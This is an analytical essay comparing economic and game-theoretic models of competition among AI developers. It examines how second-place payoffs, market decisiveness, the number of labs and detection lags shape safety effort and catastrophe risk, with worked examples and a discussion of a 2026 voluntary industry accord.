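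Some influential people believe the prize will be decisive. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that every month of lead will matter. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "speed wins". They fear that such beliefs may themselves cause a race, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. But countries that race because they believe only first place brings a reward could still find that several places do.

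Anthropic's conduct suggests that it does not treat every month as decisive. It delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay would leave the company behind by a factor of about 1.27. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei also said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back an earlier model, Mythos. But the newsletter notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date, and that the company kept releasing new products in the meantime.

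## Adding a second prize to models of the race to general AI

A developer that wants to finish first can save time by taking fewer precautions. A second prize makes losing less bad, so it should make developers more careful. Some models of the race to general AI (systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual tasks) support that conclusion, but another suggests that a second prize would intensify the race.

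### When skimping on safety pays

Suppose two developers are level. If both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and the winning system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. By skimping on safety, one developer can raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent, but its own system would then have a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If no disaster occurs, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives *L*.

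A careful developer expects

0.5 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 × *L* = 0.475 + 0.475*L*,

and one that skimps against a careful rival expects

0.6 × 0.85 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 × *L* = 0.51 + 0.38*L*.

The developer does better by skimping if 0.035 is greater than 0.095*L*, which means the loser's payoff must be less than about 0.37 of the winner's. A 60/40 split gives a ratio of 0.67, so the developer stays careful. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of a huge strategic prize cut the ratio to 0.36, which would be just low enough to make the developer skimp.

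A developer needs a larger second prize to be careful when its rival skimps. If both skimp and again have equal chances of winning, skimping is worth 0.425 + 0.425*L* to each. Being careful against a rival that skimps is worth 0.38 + 0.51*L*, so the developer also skimps if *L* is below 0.53. When *L* is between 0.37 and 0.53, each developer does whatever it expects the other to do.

The loser's payoff can differ a lot from the runner-up's revenue. If a disaster would kill everyone, surviving in second place is worth a great deal, even to a firm with no customers. But if a government fears a rival's victory as much as a disaster, its payoff from losing is zero, even if its own firms would keep half the market.

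### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this dread "enmity" in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, each of *n* teams draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

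A team that succeeds gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and this is the loser's payoff in the worked example. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much ability counts compared with skimping on safety. If μ is small, a slight cut in safety can make up for any lack of ability.

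How careful the teams are depends on what they know. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut does damage only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

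If everyone knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its lead over the next team, Δ, limits how safe it can be. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team would have to be less safe by Δ to overtake it. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for losing. The leader can therefore choose any safety up to Δ/*e* without provoking a challenge. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent.

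In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams skimp more. The table shows the risk of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 1.

| Teams | Loser's payoff | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
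| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

Raising the loser's payoff reduces the risk in every column, and adding teams increases it. The risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Nobody has measured μ for AI, so these percentages are useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

The risk in the middle column falls slowly because a weak team that took full precautions might lose to an even weaker and more careless one. With two teams, the risk stays above a third even when the loser's payoff is almost as large as the winner's. This column also has an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. At μ = 5 and a loser's payoff of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. It is lower with five because only weak teams skimp on precautions in that case, and the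 strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge by every team to give part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and both value money given away 80 per cent as much as money kept. If the winner gives away half its winnings, its payoff falls from 1 to 0.9 and the loser's rises from 0 to 0.4. By their formulas, the risk at μ = 1 falls from 67 to 45 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36, because a successful AI becomes much more likely.

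### A second prize for partial success

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the number of teams is fixed. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) let teams decide whether to compete, in what Bova and colleagues describe as a bidding contest that does not deal with safety. If a team spends *x* and its rivals spend *y* in total, its chance of building general AI is

*a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*).

The number *a* is the highest chance the team's technology allows, and *b* measures how hard the research is. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this is the lottery contest. Otherwise, the race may end without anyone succeeding.

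In Naudé and Dimitri's model, each team wants the highest chance of success it can get without expecting to lose money. With a prize of 100, a team breaks even when *b* + *x* + *y* equals 100*a*, so it keeps spending until *x* + *y* reaches 100*a* − *b*. The team with the highest 100*a* − *b* therefore spends that full amount, and no weaker team can break even. If *b* is 20 for two teams, and *a* is 0.4 for one and 0.25 for the other, the stronger team spends 20 and the weaker stays out of the race.

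The second prize in this model rewards an intermediate result, such as an advanced AI that falls short of general AI, and more than one team can win it. Suppose this prize is worth 40, and each team's chance of achieving only the intermediate result follows the same formula, with a maximum of 0.5. Each team can then spend 20 more without expecting a loss, and the stronger team now spends 40.

Naudé and Dimitri say that a second prize will bring in more competitors, but in their formal result only the strongest team still competes. They get a second entrant by changing the teams' goals. If the stronger team wants profit, it spends less, and a weaker team that still wants the best chance of success may enter. Combining that change with the second prize does bring in more competitors.

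| What the stronger team wants | Second prize | Stronger team spends | Weaker team spends | Chance that general AI is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of success | None | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| | 40 | 40 | 0 | 27% |
| Profit | None | 8.3 | 0 | 12% |
| | 40 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 18% |

The second prize makes general AI more likely in both cases, whether or not another team enters. It can also start a race that nobody would otherwise have joined. If the research were harder, with *b* = 50, neither team could break even on the first prize alone, but the stronger team would spend 10 if there were also a second prize.

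*Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) again singles out the second prize and the teams' goals as factors that may matter. The 2020 article proposes a publicly funded second prize as one remedy, along with a tax and public procurement, because the prize would raise the investment needed to compete. But nothing in the model would turn extra investment into safety.

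### More careful racers, and more of them

Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher payoff for losers gives teams that are already racing less reason to skimp on safety. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a second prize makes racing more attractive, but teams don't choose how careful to be. The two results are compatible, since a real second prize could have both effects.

In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With two teams, μ = 1 and a loser's payoff of 0, the risk is 50 per cent. Raising the loser's payoff to 0.4 cuts the risk to 17 per cent. If the second prize attracts a third team, the risk rises to 44 per cent. With a fourth, it reaches 58 per cent, higher than with two teams and no second prize.

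That is the risk if somebody builds general AI, and a second prize also makes it more likely that somebody will. In the profit rows of the table, the chance of somebody building it rises by half, so the risk from each system would have to fall by a third to keep the overall chance of disaster the same.

### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger. Their firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving general AI has a negative expected value for them, yet they still race. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and a disaster is worth −150, so that general AI is worth building only if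 the risk of disaster is below 40 per cent. If the risk is 35 per cent with two firms and 45 per cent with three, adding the third firm makes the expected value negative.

Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent and a catastrophe would cost every firm 150. A firm that stays out while a rival builds general AI expects to lose 75. If it joins, wins half the time and does not change the risk, it expects to lose only 50. Joining therefore leaves it 25 better off, even though both firms would prefer that neither raced.

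Suppose there is also a second prize of 60, paid if the AI succeeds. If only firms that race can earn it, joining improves the firm's position by 40 instead of 25. If firms that stay out receive it too, joining improves the firm's position by only 10. The second prize therefore encourages entry when it is a runner-up's revenue and discourages entry when it is a benefit everyone gets, such as the gifts in Bova and colleagues' model.

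In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses when the number of firms passes the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then put more into precautions as well as speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", under which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. It recommends combining prize sharing with private liability for harm. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay 0.3 if its own system caused a disaster would skimp on safety only if the loser's payoff were below 0.16, compared with 0.37 without liability. A smaller second prize would therefore be enough to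 prevent skimping, provided the developer expected someone to survive the disaster and collect the payment.

### Whether two rivals are worse than ten

Polborn, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he found that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. His players choose how much to restrain a technology, and less restraint makes it both stronger and more dangerous. The player who restrains it least determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone, even if another player wins.

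The results conflict because the models differ on whose carelessness causes harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's skimping on safety causes harm only if that team wins. Each team wins less often when there are more teams, so the expected harm from skimping falls. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, skimping still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers itself whether or not it wins, and with more players, a little more recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the danger comes only from the winning system or from every system that competes.

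Polborn's results also show that a high loser's payoff may not be enough to keep the risk of catastrophe low. He sets the payoff at 0 for losing, π for winning and −1 for a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, losing is 91 per cent as good as winning when both are measured from the catastrophe payoff. Suppose that the risk is the square of the least restrained player's activity level, which runs from 0 to just under 1. With two players and the same π, his condition then gives a risk in the safest equilibrium of 1.2 per cent at a decisiveness of 1 and 19 per cent at a decisiveness of 20. With ten players and a decisiveness of 1, the risk is 0.4 per cent.

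His rule for each player's chance of winning can also describe each player's share of the reward. Replacing the lottery with proportional sharing would therefore leave the players just as reckless, unless it also made small advantages less decisive.

### Releasing early or waiting to learn

A developer can also hurry by releasing a system before it knows whether the system is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release a system in either of two periods. Releasing in the first period reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the system and pays for part of the harm. A firm that waits can test its system privately, though the tests may miss a fault.

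Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If one releases a safe system early and the other follows one period later, the early firm keeps more than half the market and the late firm gets the rest. The late firm's share is the second prize, and its size can vary in the model.

Suppose the whole market earns 100 per period, each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch every fault, and an unsafe system costs a firm serving the whole market 1,000. A firm that releases early then loses 10 on average in the first period and learns nothing it could not have learned from a test. But if both systems turn out to be safe, it keeps more of the market later. If the firms give equal weight to both periods, Choi and colleagues' assumptions lead to these predictions.

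| Late firm's share of the market | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Below 38 per cent | Both release early |
| 38 to 44 per cent | Both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects |
| Above 44 per cent | Both wait |

A 60/40 split falls in the middle row. If its rival releases early, a firm stands to lose more by waiting and less by releasing early too, because the two share the first period's risky market. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. They also find that firms are more likely to rush if their systems tend to have the same faults, as systems built with similar methods may. This is because both systems are then more often safe at the same time, which is when an early lead benefits a firm.

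Shared faults can instead make firms wait too long, because each firm can learn whether its own system is safe from the other's release. Suppose the two systems are always either both safe or both unsafe, tests catch 70 per cent of faults, and a fault costs 1,500. If both firms release early, they expect to earn 30 between them, compared with 13.5 if both wait. Under a 60/40 split, a firm that released early alone would expect to lose 6, so both wait. Under 80/20, one releases early and the other learns from it. Under 90/10, both release early.

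A generous second prize can therefore prevent an experiment that would have left both firms better off. This may be good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is generally best for neither firm to release early, unless the second period counts for much more than the first.

### Which models can answer the question

Only models that vary what the loser gets can predict the effect of a second prize. The others hold the prizes fixed and vary something else, such as the number of firms.

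| Model | What the loser gets | Does the model vary it? | Do firms choose how careful to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 − *e*, where winning is worth 1 and disaster 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Nothing, or a prize for partial success | Yes | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Far less than the winner, by assumption | No | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | Between nothing and half the market, if it releases late | Yes | Yes, by choosing when to release |
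| Polborn | 0, where disaster is worth −1 | No, only the first prize and decisiveness | Yes |

All five pay by order of finish, performance or result. None lets the first prize shrink gradually the later it is won, or lets the loser's payoff, the firms' caution and the number of competitors all adjust together. For AI, the main unknown is how many more firms a second prize would attract. OpenAI's heavy costs suggest that few could afford to enter, in which case the gain in caution would probably outweigh the effect of extra entry. But xAI's rapid rise suggests that a firm with enough money could join quickly if second place looked worth having.

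## Predicting speed when the danger is shared

In the one-shot safety models of the previous section, most developers chose how careful to be. A developer can also create danger by going fast, because it then has less time to learn how to control what it is building. Going fast improves its chance of the prize, while its rivals bear part of the danger. Its speed therefore depends on how much a lead affects the prize.

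Two models from 2026 let this decisiveness vary, from equal expected shares to winner-take-all.

### What one lab loses by waiting a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff period that begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

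The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Adding it up over the whole takeoff gives the total hazard, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them had to gain. Delay gives safety researchers time to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems already running. At the baseline speed, the benefit from learning is about four times as large as the harm from longer exposure.

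If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a guaranteed stake and one also wins a prize. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*ᵏ, where *k* is decisiveness. At *k* = 0 the prize is a lottery unaffected by arrival dates, and as *k* grows the first lab to arrive becomes almost certain to win. Only differences in arrival dates matter, so if every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's chances would change.

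Suppose there are *N* labs, the monthly discount rate is *r*, and the prize makes up a share *s* of everything the labs stand to gain. When the labs are level, a lab that takes a month longer loses a fraction *r* of the value of its expected reward because the reward comes later. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by a fraction *k*(*N* − 1)/*N*, and the prize makes up a fraction *s* of what the lab expects to receive.

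In return, the danger falls. Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard if every lab took a month longer. One lab acting alone achieves only *V*/*N*, so it accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *ks*(*N* − 1)/*N*, or *V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*.

Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, *k* = 0.075 and *s* = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent, so a lab accepts a month's delay only if *V* is at least that high. If a common rule set the same research share for all the labs, no lab's chance of the prize would change, and the labs together would count the whole reduction in danger. They would then accept the delay if *V* were at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent, which is one thirty-third of the threshold for a lab acting alone.

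If all three labs are racing at the baseline speed and each takes a month longer, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 73 per cent. If only one lab takes the extra month, the probability falls to a little over 74 per cent, and that lab alone bears the disadvantage of being late.

### How decisiveness changes the takeoff

The table gives Gan's results for different levels of decisiveness. The second column, calculated from his formula, shows what a year's lead over two rivals tied with each other would be worth.

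| | Chance of the prize with a year's lead | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | – | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No contest (*k* = 0) | 33% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 44% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Baseline (*k* = 0.075) | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Double the baseline | 75% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

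Most of the increase in danger comes at low levels of decisiveness. Raising the chance of winning with a year-long lead from 33 to 44 per cent adds 37 percentage points to the risk, while raising it from 55 to 75 per cent adds only six. A market can therefore be far from winner-take-all and still reward speed enough to make the race dangerous.

The tiny research shares in the first two rows look less strange given the growth in computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows about 570-fold in 55 months. By then, 0.33 per cent of the total is nearly four times as much as half of the starting total.

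The condition depends on decisiveness and the size of the prize only through their product, so shrinking the prize relative to the guaranteed stake has the same effect as reducing decisiveness. In the baseline, the stake is worth 1 and the prize 3, so the winner gets 4 and each of the others gets 1, a second-place ratio of 0.25. If *k* stays the same and the prize falls to 1, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe drops to 49 per cent. If the prize rises to 9, the ratio is 0.1 and the risk is 81 per cent.

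More labs also make the race faster. With the same stake and prize, two labs would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, three would spend 50 per cent and four would spend 95 per cent. The risk rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Each newcomer brings its own resources, unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

That comparison keeps the total hazard at any common speed the same as labs are added, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share of it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure from the contest is greatest with three labs and then declines. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rose with each added lab.

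### How much of the danger the contest explains

These figures come from a scenario in which Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. He then solved for the value of *k* that would make them choose to do so, rather than measuring *k* in any market. The contest accounts for 94 per cent of the gap between the 8.25 per cent threshold and the 0.25 per cent one, largely because of the assumed speed. Discounting and shared danger alone could not produce such a fast race in the model, but this is not evidence that real labs are racing for a prize.

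The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways to regulate AI development. Gan treats 75 per cent as the top of a range and also reports results for 25 per cent. When AI is less dangerous, a smaller *k* is enough to explain a fast race. At 25 per cent, a racing lab's threshold is only 1.7 per cent, and by his formula the *k* needed to explain the assumed speed is about 0.01. With that *k*, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by just 1.12.

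The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. Labs race because the contest rewards them for being early and because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. In the 75 per cent case, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that provides only 39 per cent of the common rule's reduction.

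| Contest's part in the gap | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including a better chance of winning the prize. So neither 91 nor 39 per cent is the true figure, and anyone who says competition causes "most" of the danger should specify what else has changed.

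The method fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and shared danger would then push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI were 5 to 10 per cent, though those estimates were not conditional on a full-speed takeoff. The method also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of *k* then makes the assumed speed an equilibrium. With *k* held at 0.075 and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, labs would spend as much as possible on research, because a shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months and rushing through it avoids more exposure.

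Waiting helps only if safety research is productive. Otherwise, an extra month only adds exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

The model's most important omission is revenue during the takeoff. A lab that spends 95 per cent of its computing power on research and 5 per cent on safety has none left to serve customers, but the model doesn't count the lost revenue. Real labs need those customers, or patient investors, to pay for their chips. The common rule also maximises only what the labs stand to gain, leaving out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe and whatever customers gain from having better AI sooner.

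### What rivals do when one lab slows down

In Gan's baseline, if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. If the first lab instead cuts its share to 5 per cent, the other two cut theirs to 44 per cent and the risk falls to 65 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if all three cut to 5 per cent.

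When one lab in a three-way race drops back, its rivals have more reason to speed up, because a lead raises the chance of winning by more when there are only two serious contenders. But each rival's chances have also improved, so it expects a larger reward and has more to lose in a catastrophe. When the prize is large relative to the stake, this second effect is stronger and the rivals slow down.

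When one of *N* level labs eases off slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the stake, which means a second-place ratio below 0.25. Above that ratio, the race is slower to begin with, but a lab that eases off slightly makes its rivals speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows down.

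A pledge by all the labs to slow down would not hold either, because each would gain by going faster once the others had slowed. This result depends on the model's assumption that labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, which prevents them from responding later to a rival that breaks its word.

### Ending the contest by publishing

Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could improve its chance of the prize by going faster. Because each lab's research would advance every lab equally, it would change the total hazard in proportion to how much it changed the arrival date. A lab would then accept a month's delay if *V* ≥ *r*, the same condition as under a common rule.

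This reverses the usual worry that openness makes AI advance too quickly. But it holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. At the baseline decisiveness, a lab that publishes six months late can still have a lead that multiplies its odds against each rival by 1.57. Any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again. Publishing safety findings, or letting outsiders monitor how much computing power goes to safety, would not have the same effect, because a lab could still get ahead on capability.

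Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing their own. He also considers only the danger that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. If people could use the findings to cause harm deliberately, publishing them would add a danger his model omits.

### How far two firms go before they stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far firms will take a dangerous technology rather than how fast. In their model, two firms each advance one step per unit of time until they stop for good. The further the leader has gone, the more dangerous the next step. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but if both stop before one happens, the danger ends and they keep earning.

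In one of their examples, a firm's earnings grow with its own technology at a rate *b* and are multiplied by its share of the market. Each step that a firm is ahead multiplies the ratio of its share to its rival's by *e*ᶜ. At *c* = 0 the two firms always split the market evenly, and at high values of *c* a firm with a small lead takes nearly all of it. So *c* measures how decisive a lead in technology level is, as *k* did for a lead in arrival date.

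Now imagine that the firms are level and one of them believes its rival is about to stop. An extra step would raise its earnings at the rate *b*, and its share, starting from a half, at the rate *c*/2. The hazard starts at *h* and grows at the rate *w* with each step. The firm wants to stop once the hazard is as large as its proportional gain:

*h* × *e*ʷˣ = *b* + *c*/2, so *x* = (1/*w*) × ln((*b* + *c*/2)/*h*).

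This distance *x* is a ceiling if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops at *x* knows that its rival, now level with an opponent that can't move, will prefer to stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race there, and neither gains by going further.

There is also a lower bound on how far the last firm to stop will go, which is the distance it would go if its rival had never left the starting point. This is because it gains at least as much from another step as it would in that case. Fudenberg and Koh use *b* = 0.3, *h* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.4. Their formulas give the following results, and the risk in the last two columns is calculated from the hazard.

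| *c* | Market share of a firm one step ahead | Lower bound | Ceiling | Risk of disaster by the lower bound | Risk by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

If the two firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 whatever the value of *c*. Their shares stay equal when they advance together, so neither gains the *c*/2 that motivates each to continue. With an even split, they also stop at 1.0 when they compete. Any progress beyond 1.0 comes from each firm trying to take a share that the other will win back.

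The ceiling rises steadily with *c*, but the lower bound rises and then falls. The lower bound depends on a firm whose rival is stuck at the start. When *c* is small, raising it gives that firm more reason to advance, because its market share responds more to its lead. When *c* is large, the firm soon has almost the whole market and can gain little more. At *c* = 1 it has 87 per cent of the market when it reaches the lower bound, and at *c* = 2 it has 96 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the lower bound falls because the leading firm has little left to gain, although they describe the fall as the discouragement of a laggard.

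A more decisive market therefore makes the outcome harder to predict and potentially more dangerous. In one type of equilibrium, the firms expect a particular one of them to stop first. At these parameters, they stop together at the ceiling when *c* is below about 1.8. Above that, they stop at different times and neither reaches the ceiling, because the first to stop prefers a smaller share to continuing the race.

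The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that danger ends when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping doesn't remove the risk a firm already faces, so the firm compares its gain from another step with the proportional growth in risk. With the same numbers and any *c* of 0.2 or more, the gain always exceeds that growth, so there is no ceiling. Greater background danger can also prolong the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

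### Seeing a rival stop and trusting it to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh use these remarks to introduce the problem of firms that would all prefer to stop together but do not want to stop alone.

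If it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger in the meantime. When the average delay is too long, an equilibrium exists in which both firms race until a disaster occurs. When detection is fast enough, they stop in finite time, though they may overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop first. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

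Faster detection does not always help when firms distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. The hazard is high enough that disaster would come after one unit of time on average, so even this little trust can matter.

| Average time to detect a stop | What rational firms do |
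|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | May all stop at once, or may race forever |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 units | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| Less than about 0.6 units | One may stop first, and the other stops once it sees this |

In the middle row, detection is fast enough that a firm would rather keep racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms do that, neither stops. In the last row, stopping together still fails for the same reason, but a rational rival responds so quickly that stopping first is worth the risk.

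### Slowing down without stopping

Real labs can pause and start again, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm is beyond the threshold. The firms can race or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold. AI Futures Project uses "pacing" in a similar sense, to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability.

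A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate *u*, and its rival's progress reduces it at the smaller rate *v*. If both race, their profits grow at *u* − *v*, and if both pace, at *g*(*u* − *v*) without danger. Racing is therefore better for both only if the hazard is below the growth they would give up by pacing,

(1 − *g*)(*u* − *v*).

If a firm's rival will race whatever the firm does, the rival's progress will hurt it either way. By pacing, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*u*, so it races unless the hazard is higher than that. With *u* = 2, *v* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this limit is 1 and the other is 0.5. The hazard in the table is an average that allows for danger growing as firms race further ahead of safety.

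| Hazard | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both racing and both pacing are equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. The width of this range depends on how decisive the market is. When two firms are level in the share contest from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's step forward raises its earnings at the rate *b* + *c*/2, and its rival's step lowers them at the rate *c*/2. If we use those rates for *u* and *v*, with *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.15 for any *c*. The upper limit is 0.15 with an even split, 0.4 at *c* = 1 and 0.65 at *c* = 2. This is only an approximation, because the two models differ once one firm pulls ahead, but it suggests that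 a harmful race can persist at higher levels of danger in a more decisive market, though restraint remains possible.

Restraint can last here because firms can respond to each other. Each holds back as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. If that threat is credible, the firms can sustain joint restraint whenever both prefer it to racing. Labs in Gan's model cannot make such threats, so his conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail does not apply to labs that watch each other closely.

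Labs often have better models in house than the ones they sell, which makes it harder for rivals to monitor their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, some fixed time after building it. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and keep the lead it has built. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.61 units of time. At a more moderate hazard of 0.6, the longest lag is only 0.09, so even a short period of secrecy can undo an agreement that both firms want.

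### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put controls on its models, set up an internal team to make sure those controls work, appoint an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention speed.

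Gan concludes that the four commitments will not slow the race, because none of them changes what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier. In his baseline, a lab would still refuse to delay by a month unless the same delay by every lab would cut total hazard by at least 0.0825. Making the commitments legally binding would not change this, since each lab would remain free to choose its speed.

The accord could still reduce danger by getting labs to put more effort into safety. If every lab raised safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, because speed is less dangerous when development is safer. A common rule with the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4 per cent. If audits instead made each unit of safety research more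 productive, labs would cancel between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk by going faster.

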